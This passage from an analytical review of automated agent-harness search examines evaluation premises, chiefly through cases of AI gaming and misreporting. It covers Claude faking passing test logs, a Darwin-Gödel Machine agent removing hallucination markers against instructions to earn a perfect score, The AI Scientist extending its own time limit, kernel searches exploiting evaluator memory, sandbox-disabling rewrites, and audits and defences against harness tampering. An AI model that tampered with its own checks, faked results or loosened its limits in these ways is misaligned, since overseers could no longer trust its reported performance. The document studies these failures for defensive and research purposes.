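|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent may edit its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
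| Agent may also write skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The tools accounted for much of the difference. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols. When it could edit only a memory, it misjudged their size, tried combinations one by one and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that read the exact pixels and compared symbols under rotation and reflection, and the model finished all six levels in 256 actions. In another game, Opus 4.8 wrote a program that searched for the shortest solution to a tile puzzle.

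The budgets in this experiment were equal in moves but not necessarily in computation. Only game actions count towards the limit and the score, so writing and running tools counts towards neither. With the full harness, Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 132 times per game. Counting only game actions makes sense for a benchmark about learning efficiently from experience, but it makes the result weaker evidence on premise 3.

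EdgeBench provides a better match. In the five tasks Wang and colleagues used, the agent spends 12 hours writing and improving a program that plays a game such as NetHack or manages a simulated theme park. The starting harnesses were Claude Code and Codex, which their vendors have developed extensively for their own models. Time spent editing the harness counted towards the 12 hours. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, with gains in seven of the ten combinations of model and task. Each score is an average of only two runs, but harness scaling did better than using the same time to revise the game-playing program with a fixed harness.

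None of this shows that a search has found a better general design. The agent adapted each harness to the game it was scored on, and in ARC-AGI-3 it began every game from the same starting point. Wang and colleagues say they aimed to do well on each task, not to find a harness that transfers. A test of transfer would freeze the tools written for some games and use them on others. A tool that compares two screens might well work on other games, but a solver for one puzzle would not.

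Harness scaling is, in effect, a form of test-time scaling in which the agent revises its tools as well as its answers. The results are a good reason to let agents write tools while they work. In these experiments, the researchers made that choice themselves and added the commands for writing tools and skills to VISTA by hand.

### When a search pays for itself

El and colleagues measured the cost of design search with GPT-3.5 as the model inside the agents and GPT-4o as the proposer. They add the fixed cost of the search, *F*, to the cost of each later question. Let *c*₀ and *a*₀ be the cost per question and accuracy of the best handmade design, and *c*₁ and *a*₁ those of the searched one. The searched design has the lower cost per correct answer once the number of questions exceeds

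*n* = *F* / (*c*₀ × *a*₁/*a*₀ − *c*₁)

If the denominator is zero or negative, the search never recovers its cost. To avoid this, the search has to raise accuracy by a larger factor than it raises the cost per question.

On DROP and MMLU, the search broke even at about 15,000 questions, but only when the proposer ignored its earlier designs. On MGSM and GPQA, and with the other two ways of running the search, it would not break even at any number of questions. MGSM had the largest improvement, from 38.4% to as much as 53.5%. For a design with that improvement never to break even, its cost per question must have risen by roughly 40% or more, which suggests that part of its accuracy came from extra computation.

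Cheaper models don't necessarily change this. Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that switching to GPT-4o mini would cut the price of an ADAS search by two-thirds. But the switch would also cut the price of each later question by the same factor, so *n* would stay the same.

However, as El and colleagues acknowledge, cost per correct answer mainly suits tasks where a checker can discard wrong answers and the user can try again. When a mistake would have serious consequences, a more accurate design can be worth using even if each correct answer costs more.

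Zhang and colleagues did not compare the DGM with repeated attempts by its starting agent. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the $22,000 spent on the two-week run would have paid for about 3,800 attempts, or seven at each of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They defend the expense by pointing to the salaries of the engineers who build the leading coding agents, and they expect computing costs to fall.

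The price of running these searches has so far fallen only partly. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts a full DGM run with Claude 4.5 models at about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, most of it for running the benchmark. Testing on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $120 with the smaller Haiku 4.5. *TransHarness* saves money by checking new rules against recorded attempts where it can. Its search used 132.7 million tokens, not counting the original attempts, and was the cheapest of the four methods compared. Meta-Harness used over 99% of its tokens on new attempts.

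Even $22,000 is a small sum for a company whose agent handles thousands of tasks a day. Suppose a solved task is worth $50 and the new harness costs no more to run than the old one. If the new harness solves 10 more tasks in every hundred, the company recovers the $22,000 after 4,400 tasks. If the true gain on new work is 2 in every hundred, recovering it takes 22,000 tasks.

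## The agent that removed its hallucination markers

Chance, overfitting and extra computation can make a design found by search look too good even when the benchmark measures its performance correctly. Premise 4 is that the agent has not altered the measurement itself. The best-documented violation is in an appendix to the DGM paper. Zhang and colleagues asked the DGM to stop its agents from faking tool calls, and one of the resulting agents got a perfect score because it no longer wrote the markers that the researchers used to detect fakes.

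### Faked test results

To use a tool, a language model writes a request in a special format, and the harness runs the tool and returns the output. Zhang and colleagues noticed that in very long conversations with many earlier tool calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to write both the request and the output as ordinary text, so no tool ran.

In the published example, Claude was working on Django, a framework for building websites. It wrote a log showing six tests passing in 0.001 seconds, though the tests had never run, and added that this speed was expected because the tests only simulated the database program. Sakana AI explains that a made-up log like this stays in the conversation, so the agent then treats untested code as tested.

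### How the score worked

To detect faked tool records, Zhang and colleagues had the harness write special markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated these records in its own text would tend to copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's plain text indicated a fake.

They then ran the DGM as in the main experiments, except that the score now measured faking and each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks. They considered three enough because an agent that fakes calls on one task will probably do so on others. An agent could earn two points per task:

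- one point if the log contained no faked tool calls;
- another point if Claude also used a tool every time the harness called it.

The point for using tools was presumably meant to keep agents from avoiding fakes by not using tools at all. It counted only if the log contained no fakes. The final score was the average over the three tasks and ranged from 0 to 2.

If an agent either gets a point or doesn't, there is only one way to reach 1.67:

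(2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.67

Such an agent produced no detectable fakes on any task, but on one task Claude replied at least once without using a tool. Zhang and colleagues don't report the scores for each task, so the split could be different if the system awarded fractional points.

With only three tasks, a high score is weak evidence even when nobody has interfered with it. If an agent had a 30% chance of faking calls on each task, independently of the others, it would have a 34% chance of a clean log on all three.

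### The agents that scored 1.67 and 2.0

The search lasted 150 rounds. Zhang and colleagues number the agents in the archive as nodes, and node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors first improved how the harness recorded tool calls, which made fake calls easier to recognise. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from Claude's text if the harness found that no tool had run.

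Zhang and colleagues count node 96 as an honest partial solution. That seems fair, because deleting a made-up test result prevents the model from relying on it later. But an agent that deletes its fake results could get the same score as one that never produces any, and the paper doesn't separately report how often Claude still faked calls.

Node 114 scored 2.0 and was only two modifications away from the starting agent. After each tool call, the original harness logged the tool's name, input and result as separate entries, each labelled with one of the special markers. A fourth marker labelled Claude's response to the result. The new code records the same information in a nested structure with ordinary labels such as "name" and "input", and includes the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The agent had explicit instructions not to change the markers.

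After this change, Claude could imitate the log without copying a marker, so the detector had no markers to find. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent hadn't solved the underlying problem. They don't explain how it also earned the point for using tools on all three tasks, which would seem to require some record that the tools had run.

The score alone could not distinguish the hack from a real solution, which would also have scored 2.0. Sakana AI credits the discovery to the DGM's archive, which records every change to the code.

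### What later accounts confuse

Sakana AI's announcement says that the DGM "hacked its reward function" and gives the faked test log as its first example. It then describes the removed markers, so readers can easily mistake the two for one event. Claude faked the log during a programming task, and this behaviour was the reason for the experiment. Faking a log can't raise an agent's score on SWE-bench, because the benchmark's hidden tests determine whether a task has passed. It probably lowers the score, since an agent may stop too early if the log falsely shows that its code passed. Removing the markers changed the agent's own code and did raise a score.

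The agent that reached 50.0% on SWE-bench came from the main run, which was separate from the run in which node 114 removed the markers. The markors had no part in the main run's score, so node 114 is no reason to doubt the 50.0% figure. This doesn't settle whether agents in the main run tampered with anything else.

The announcement also says the DGM removed the markers "in some cases". The paper documents one case, node 114, and mentions others only in a general remark about how often hacking occurred.

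### Objective hacking and related terms

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. Node 114 is a clear case because it got a perfect score without solving the problem.

They compare it to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Joar Skalse and co-authors gave reward hacking a formal definition in 2022. Let *P* be the average reward that the system is trained to earn and *T* the average of the reward that its designers really care about. *P* is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, *a* and *b*, such that

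*P*(*b*) > *P*(*a*) but *T*(*b*) < *T*(*a*)

If node 96 is *a* and node 114 is *b*, the hallucination score satisfies the first condition because 2.0 is more than 1.67. It satisfies the second if node 96 handles fakes better, as Zhang and colleagues believe. This definition depends only on the two rewards, so it applies regardless of the agent's method or purpose.

Other researchers use the term "reward hacking" more loosely. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, applies it to any agent that optimises a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies it to agents that improve an easily computed measure without improving the true objective under more realistic evaluation. By that standard, an agent that merely overfits its search set is also hacking its reward. A separate term is still useful for the DGM because the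 system uses its score only to influence which agents it modifies next, never to train the model.

Tom Everitt and co-authors use the narrower term "reward tampering" for when an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward, either by changing the reward function or by corrupting its input. Node 114 left the scoring functions unchanged but removed information they needed. The harness that chose LiveMath's always-correct option did not tamper with its reward, because the benchmark recorded its answers accurately. Both count as objective hacking in the broad sense, because they got high scores without the ability the scores were meant to measure, but only node 114 violates premise 4.

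Node 114 should keep its perfect score on new SWE-bench tasks, because its harness doesn't write the markers on any task. Held-out tasks can reveal that a design overfits its search set, but they don't protect against this kind of change.

Zhang and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Markers in Claude's text were a reasonable sign of faking until a search began to favour agents whose text contained none. The law is a good reason to expect trouble, but it applies equally to overfitting, objective hacking and tampering, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

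### Evasion or a careless edit?

The Decoder's news report *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* says that the system "deliberately" removed the markers, but the DGM paper doesn't establish that the removal was deliberate.

The change looks like routine code cleanup. Programmers often replace a list of labelled entries with a nested record, and the new version keeps all the information about each call. Claude also doesn't choose which feature to add, because OpenAI's o1 generates the DGM's requests. If o1's request was for a more structured log, Claude may simply have followed it. The paper doesn't include the wording of that request or of the instruction about the markers.

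There is also some evidence for evasion. The comment mentions the markers, so Claude had not merely overlooked them, and the change broke an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues also hid the functions that checked for fakes while the agent was modifying itself, and they report that objective hacking was more frequent when these functions were visible. One would expect this if the models used their knowledge of the check to get around it. However, the paper gives no counts, and visible code may also be easier to break by accident.

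An older experiment suggests how often such edits might occur. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had language models rewrite a program that improves other programs. One setting in the code kept new programs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do. The researchers generated 10,000 rewrites with each model and searched them for text that would turn off or bypass the sandbox. They found it in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. With a warning not to change the setting, the rates were 0.46% and 0.17%, so the warning had no measurable benefit. The models' comments contained reasons such as efficiency and nothing malicious, though Zelikman and colleagues add that a model's "intent" is ill-defined.

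Suppose that DGM agents remove a safeguard as rarely as GPT-4 did. The chance that at least one of 150 modifications does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0042)¹⁵⁰ = 47%

If only about half of the new agents still work, as in the main SWE-bench run, the chance is about 28%. These figures are only a rough guide because the models and tasks were different. But a search that favours high scores needs only one such edit, and it will favour that edit whether it was a trick or a mistake.

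Zelikman and colleagues saw this kind of selection. Their program was supposed to limit how often it called the language model. When they did not strictly enforce the limits, most of the early rewrites still stayed within them. Those that ignored the limits did better, so the system identified them as improvements. Some rewrites left the limits out, supposedly to simplify the code.

Selection can produce what looks like deception even in programs that nobody would say had a plan. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes a 2001 experiment by Claus Wilke and others with small programs that copied themselves. The researchers tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying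 during the test.

The edit broke an instruction and earned a perfect score, but the evidence doesn't show that either model was trying to fool the detector. Zhang and colleagues have published the models' output from the experiments, which could help settle the question. A request from o1 for tidier logs would favour the innocent explanation, while a remark about avoiding detection would be strong evidence against it. A further experiment could have Claude implement the same request many times, and tell it in half of the attempts how the score uses the markers. If Claude removed them more often in those attempts, the information would evidently be influencing the edit.

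Node 114's score is false whether the agent removed the markers carelessly or to raise its score, so premise 4 fails for that node. Intent matters more for choosing safeguards. Putting the markers out of the agent's reach prevents careless edits, but an agent trying to raise its score may look for another way.

### Hiding the checking code

Hiding the checking functions seems to have reduced objective hacking, but without counts it's impossible to tell by how much. It didn't prevent the hack at node 114 because it hid only the part of the detector that looked for markers. The code that wrote the markers was part of the agent, which could edit it.

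Hiding the functions could even make an accident more likely, because a programmer who can't see what a label is for has less reason to keep it and may replace it with something neater. The search also still favours agents with high scores, so it can find a weakness in the check by trial and error, even if no model has read the check.

Moving the logging out of the agent's code would be safer. The program that runs the tools could keep a record where the agent can't change it, much like the read-only logs in AHE.

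A simple control test would also have caught node 114. Before scoring an agent, the system could have it make one real tool call and check that the markers appear in the log. The DGM counted an absence of markers in Claude's text as a sign of honesty, although a broken detector gives the same result.

This control test would repair the score, whereas locking the logging code would repair the agent's environment. Dharna and colleagues make a related distinction between agents that exploit a badly specified objective and agents that exploit a flaw in their environment. They acknowledge that the classification can depend on whether researchers choose to repair the objective or the environment. Node 114 is a borderline case because either repair would have worked.

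### Time limits and faster programs

Two other systems from Sakana AI and its collaborators got around restrictions in different ways. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a system that thinks of machine-learning research ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and produces a paper on the results. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Dharna and colleagues print one such edit, which changed the limit from two hours to four. The system could do this because the limit was in code it could edit, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge using minimal sandboxing. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the system, reports the same behaviour and weakness.

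This is less serious than removing the markers, because an experiment that runs for four hours has still run, and its results may be valid. It mainly undermines comparisons that assume equal computation, so it bears more on premise 3 than on premise 4.

In another run, The AI Scientist added a command that made its experiment relaunch itself, and processes multiplied until someone intervened. The system's makers later described this to Dharna and colleagues as one of several "sneaky" ways to run code for longer. But the script achieved nothing and eventually crashed, so a programming mistake explains it at least as well.

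The AI CUDA Engineer is closer to node 114, because its false results came from a failure of the test. This system, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025, uses language models and an evolutionary search to write faster CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia graphics chips. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana AI admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" which sometimes allowed it to avoid the check for correctness.

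*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how this kind of exploit can work on KernelBench, a standard benchmark for such programs. The test runs a correct reference kernel before the new one, so the new kernel could return the reference kernel's answer instead of computing its own. It would then appear both correct and extremely fast.

Google DeepMind had a similar experience with FunSearch, a system that searches for programs to solve mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch located the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. He suspects that reward hacking is especially likely when the evaluator runs code written by a language model, because the code can interfere with the environment it runs in.

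Later work at Sakana AI gives some idea of how much such flaws can inflate a result. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer kernel-writing system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average kernel was 3.13 times as fast as the original, but the figure fell to 1.49 without the tasks that had exploitable flaws. Some of the false speedups were between 50-fold and 120-fold.

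Some of these kernels left out operations that a flawed task had made unnecessary, and others worked only for the particular inputs in the test. Neither kind needed to change the system that wrote it. Lange and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark that tests each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions. Their system still found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard versions on the new benchmark's tasks, so the search produced real improvements as well as false ones.

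## How common is tampering in self-improving systems?

The DGM agent that removed its hallucination markers is a single case from one experiment. Premise 4, that the agent has not altered its own measurement, is much more doubtful if such edits are routine. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, had a language model check the published records of five systems, change by change. The model reported tampering in most iterations of three of them. These figures include much more than cheating, and the model's mistakes could account for many of the findings.

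### What counts as tampering

Wang and colleagues treat all the edits a system makes in one iteration as a single change. A change counts as harness tampering if it introduces a fault in how the system runs, measures, records or selects agents, or in what it passes on to later iterations. In their opening example, most of the change is harmless, but two lines overwrite the agent's accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves that value.

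They classify each case on two axes. One is where in the loop the fault occurs: execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation. The overwritten accuracy is a recording fault, because the program had already computed the correct figure. Removing the DGM's markers would probably be a recording fault too.

The other axis is the obligation that the edit breaks. The overwritten accuracy breaks "representational fidelity", the rule that a record must match the result it represents. The other six obligations are that:

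- a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it
- the system follows its set procedure
- actions stay within the permitted limits
- protected files stay intact
- each result belongs to the right version and run
- nothing required is missing

An agent that left its failed tasks out of an average would break the last of these.

### Testing the auditors on planted edits

Real changes come without labels showing which edits are tampering, so Wang and colleagues added edits that they could label. They took recorded changes from the DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for good sequences of model calls. For each change, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair go in the same place and seem to do the same job, but only one breaks an obligation. Because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both, an auditor can't identify the tampering just by recognising the model's coding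 style.

When told which lines to judge, the best models were right about 90% of the time. Finding the bad edits in a whole change was harder, as the table shows for five of the auditors.

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
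| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The small Qwen model found most of the tampering by flagging nearly everything. Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real audit because it was cheap and fairly accurate.

Luna was much worse at explaining tampering than at detecting it. It named the right place in the loop for 40.2% of the planted edits and the right obligation for 46.0%, counting missed edits as wrong. Among the edits it found, the figures were about 54% and 61%.

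### The audit's results

The table gives Luna's findings for the main runs of each system. ScientistOne is an automated research system that doesn't rewrite its own harness, but its agents can edit their workspace and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | – |
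| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives averages over several runs. It has no figure for ADAS because the published records don't show which agent descended from which. The audit left out side experiments, so these figures probably don't include the agent that removed its markers.

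### How many findings are false alarms?

Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless planted edits. That sounds low, but one iteration can contain many edits, and a single false flag is enough to count the whole iteration as tampered. If a change has ten harmless edits and Luna's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ = 48%

The same problem affects the number of findings. With 19 harmless edits per change, false flags alone would produce the DGM's average of 1.18 findings. With ten, the same average would imply about 0.8 real cases per iteration, after allowing for tampering that Luna misses. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the size of the changes. AFlow's low rate may just reflect small changes, since false flags from three harmless edits per change would be enough to produce it.

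These calculations could also overstate Luna's false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the harmless edits to resemble tampering, and ordinary edits may be easier to recognize as harmless. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so its count probably omits some real cases. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the rates they report are based on Luna's counts, uncorrected for false alarms or missed cases.

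Luna seems to have found roughly one fault in nearly every ADAS agent. It averaged 1.12 findings per iteration, and only 15% of iterations had none. If the findings fell at random, about a third would have had none, so random errors don't explain the result well. The pattern suggests that Luna kept flagging the same kind of thing, which could be a real fault common to these agents or a false alarm that the auditor tends to repeat.

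### Faults that may not affect the score

Wang and colleagues describe tampering as a change that raises measured performance without a real gain in ability. But their labels don't depend on whether the score rose or what the model intended. Ignoring intent makes sense for an audit, because it is easier to check what code does than why a model wrote it. Under these labels, a careless logging change can count as tampering even if it never affected a score.

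In their own review of the DGM's agents, Zhang and colleagues looked for harmful behaviour and found nothing malicious. This is compatible with a 63.1% tampering rate because Luna looked for broken obligations, and a program can lose records or mislabel a result without malice. Neither review shows that the DGM's scores are wrong.

The Hyperagents findings show why the difference matters. Luna put 59% of them in the evaluation category, but the official evaluation in the main Hyperagents experiments was fixed, so many of these findings probably concern checks and performance records that the agents built for their own use. A fault in these could mislead agents in later rounds, but it wouldn't directly change the score the researchers reported. Some findings may also be in the wrong category, given how often Luna mislabelled the planted edits.

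To measure how much tampering affects scores, researchers would have to undo each flagged edit and rerun the agent, as Ding and colleagues do with shortcuts. Wang and colleagues did not do this, so nobody can tell from their findings how many points, if any, came from tampering. Tampering could have contributed nothing to the DGM's 30-point gain on SWE-bench, even if all 3.5 findings in its best agents are real.

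### Faults that later agents inherit

In the DGM and Hyperagents, some faults from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. An agent that modifies itself starts from its parent's code, so a fault stays until some descendant removes it. If the fault doesn't lower the score, the search doesn't favor descendants that remove it.

This persistence does not show that the search favours tampered agents. At the average rate, three DGM modifications would produce about 3.5 findings, and five or six Hyperagents modifications would produce 5.2. A final agent's ancestry can easily include that many modifications. A better test would compare the ancestors of winning agents with agents that left no successful descendants. If selection rewards tampering, the winners' ancestors should have more findings per modification.

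False alarms persist in the same way. If Luna wrongly flags a harmless function in the third iteration and no later agent removes the function, that finding still applies to the final agent.

### Measuring the damage with hidden tests

Researchers can also measure the problem without reading the code, by checking whether higher scores come with better results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, that took this approach with agents that repeatedly rewrite a program to improve it. The agents could see one score while they worked, but not a second, more realistic one. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not.

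The study used 43 KernelBench tasks, in which the visible score was the speed of a GPU kernel on its own and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with that kernel. It also used ten ALE-Bench contest problems, each with a few visible test cases and a larger hidden set. Across three models and several versions of the agent, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results improved the visible score without a real gain.

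The problem grew as the agents kept working on KernelBench. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. Most real improvements seem to come early, while the visible score can keep rising.

These figures measure consequences, which Luna's audit does not, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. But they are not tampering rates. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 2% of training time speeds up training by only about 1%. If timing noise hid that gain, the kernel would count as a hack even though it was a legitimate improvement. On ALE-Bench, ordinary overfitting to the visible cases also counts as a hack. And the agents in this study were rewriting other programs, not their own harnesses.

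The main SpecBench study uses the same idea on 30 larger programming tasks. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests use them together. The gap is

reward hacking gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It built a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

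Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed when combined. This is why one program in a database task passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Even a C compiler that Claude built under close human supervision had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs.

An ordinary held-out set would not necessarily reveal these faults. The hidden tests work because they check the same requirements in a different way.

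### Self-improvement can also reduce hacking

Two other studies found less hacking after a search. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. Each agent optimises programs using a visible score, but AIDE² keeps a new agent only if its programs do better on hidden data. In one run, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

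Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on KernelBench tasks that were not used in the search. The hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for an agent from the middle of the run and 32% for the final one. An agent that people had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%. With only 38 test cases, the fall from 55% to 32% is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. The final agent hacked in only three fewer cases than the human-built one, a difference that could easily be chance.

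One of the rewrites included a patch that stopped a broken scoring script from failing every test case whenever a single case crashed. The repair was useful, but it also shows that an agent's code could affect its supposedly private score. Some of the rise in that score may come from the repair. An auditor looking only for edits that affect evaluation might well have flagged the patch as tampering.

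*DarwinX* (2026) reports a larger drop in rule-breaking on 1,260 held-out tasks. Before the search, an audit found 293 violations, including 155 cases of interference with the evaluation. Afterwards it found 17, all of them direct changes to stored data. The success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, even with every rule-breaking attempt counted as a failure. The paper notes that guards added while the agent was running may have caused some of this improvement. Its figures count what agents did during tasks, so they aren't comparable with Luna's findings about harness code.

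### Catching tampering while the search runs

An audit after the search can't stop a tampered agent from having descendants. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a search that checks candidates as it goes. A second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper never uses a flagged candidate as a parent, so a hack it catches can't spread through the search.

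How well this works depends on the inspector. At Luna's error rates, such a filter would reject about half of all honest changes with ten edits and let through a quarter of the tampered ones. If a search produced four tampered candidates with one bad edit each, there would be a 69% chance that at least one got past the filter, and its false score would then help it become a parent. An inspector could do better than Luna, but it would have many chances to fail in a search that produces hundreds of candidates.

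Evidence on other inspectors is mixed. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a test in which AI agents build other agents, found attacks during ordinary runs. Its auditor agreed with a human on all eight verdicts they compared, but eight cases are too few to establish high accuracy. An auditor that agreed only 70% of the time would match the human on all eight about once in 17 tries. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that current AI research agents do not locate hacks well enough.

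Asking an agent to review its own work takes fewer resources but is less reliable. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, having the model look for hacks whenever its visible score reached a new high cut the hacking rate on KernelBench from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Checking the scoring code before the search starts can remove some weaknesses. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves programs. An AI critic looked for common loopholes in each user's scoring code before the search. It caught many, but new hacks still often appeared during the search. One user found that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and changed what its length meant.

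### What a protected evaluator can guarantee

The most direct defence is to keep the scoring code where the agent can't change it. *Harmony Harness* (2026) notes that the Meta-Harness code doesn't protect the grading files, so any protection has to come from outside the harness. The search in *Harmony Harness* also produced a false perfect score on 30 security tasks. In that version, the proposer saw the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any candidate that didn't lower the pass rate on those tasks.

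*Evo-Bench* (2026) uses much stricter separation. The proposer can read the validation results but can write only to the harness and its own working folder. Each test run gets a fixed copy of the harness, a new workspace and a version of the task without the answers. The held-out test starts only after the search ends, and the proposer never sees its results. Some tasks need web access, which could also expose answers, so another AI agent reads the full logs for signs of cheating.

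Such measures can guarantee that the intended scoring code produced the score, provided that the separation works. It failed in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a search for programs that decide which parts of a long text a language model keeps in memory. The search tool, OpenEvolve, marked the code that the model was allowed to edit but did not enforce those limits, and a later candidate changed code that was supposed to be locked. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends comparing the locked code before and after each edit, which would catch such a change.

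A locked evaluator can also have gaps. In the same memory experiment, two early programs matched the score of a model with no memory limit because the evaluator never checked whether they kept to the limit. *SEIS* (2026) describes a similar failure in a search for faster software to run language models. One version gave the same probabilities as the original on every multiple-choice question but did worse at writing out answers, which the evaluation had not tested.

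An agent can find the answers without changing the scoring code, so Atinafu and Cohen (2026) treat changing the evaluator and reading held-out data as separate problems. Their benchmark tracks the edits an agent makes and the files it opens.

Existing benchmarks have many exploitable weaknesses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, in which three leading models were told to cheat but could not see the scoring code. They succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and on 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Closing one weakness often left another open. The harnesses tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were not told to cheat, so the audit doesn't show that they did, but a search that rewards only the score could find the same weaknesses.

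Audits of each change remain useful because they can uncover faults that nobody thought to test for. They need a complete record of the code, and someone has to decide when to audit. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments at the wrong times, because they tie them to model training. The DGM never retrains its model, so under such a schedule it could rewrite most of its own code without triggering a new assessment.

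## Are handcrafted agents a fair comparison?

The claim about searched designs is a comparison with handcrafted ones. If people fit their agents to a benchmark as closely as a search does, overfitting inflates both scores and may not change the ranking. So whether the comparison is fair (premise 5) depends on how much each side overfits and on whether both had the same model, tasks and number of attempts.

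### How people overfit

Human developers also write benchmark details into their agents. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) examines STeP, an agent that then led the WebArena benchmark with a score of 35.8%, over 10 points ahead of the next agent. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab, and STeP's developers wrote fixed procedures for these kinds of task. For example, to open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, the agent adds "/user/" and the username to the site's address, a method that would fail if the site changed its address format.

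STeP's handwritten shortcut is much like the benchmark-wide shortcuts that Ding and colleagues found in searched harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues accept that it made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted to automate fixed tasks known in advance. But its score is a misleading guide to performance on real websites.

Few benchmarks at the time could have exposed such shortcuts. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 17 benchmarks and found that seven had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one. Only five had a held-out set, or a plan for one, that suited the kind of agent they seemed to test.

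Newer evidence comes from programming. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that its makers had trained for use with SWE-agent, a handcrafted harness. When asked to write a single method in Django, the model scored 66.6 without the harness, 39.6 with the harness and a ten-step limit, and 63.5 with the harness and a 75-step limit. The harness may simply waste steps on short tasks, but a team that tests only on bug reports would not notice this.

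### Does a search overfit more?

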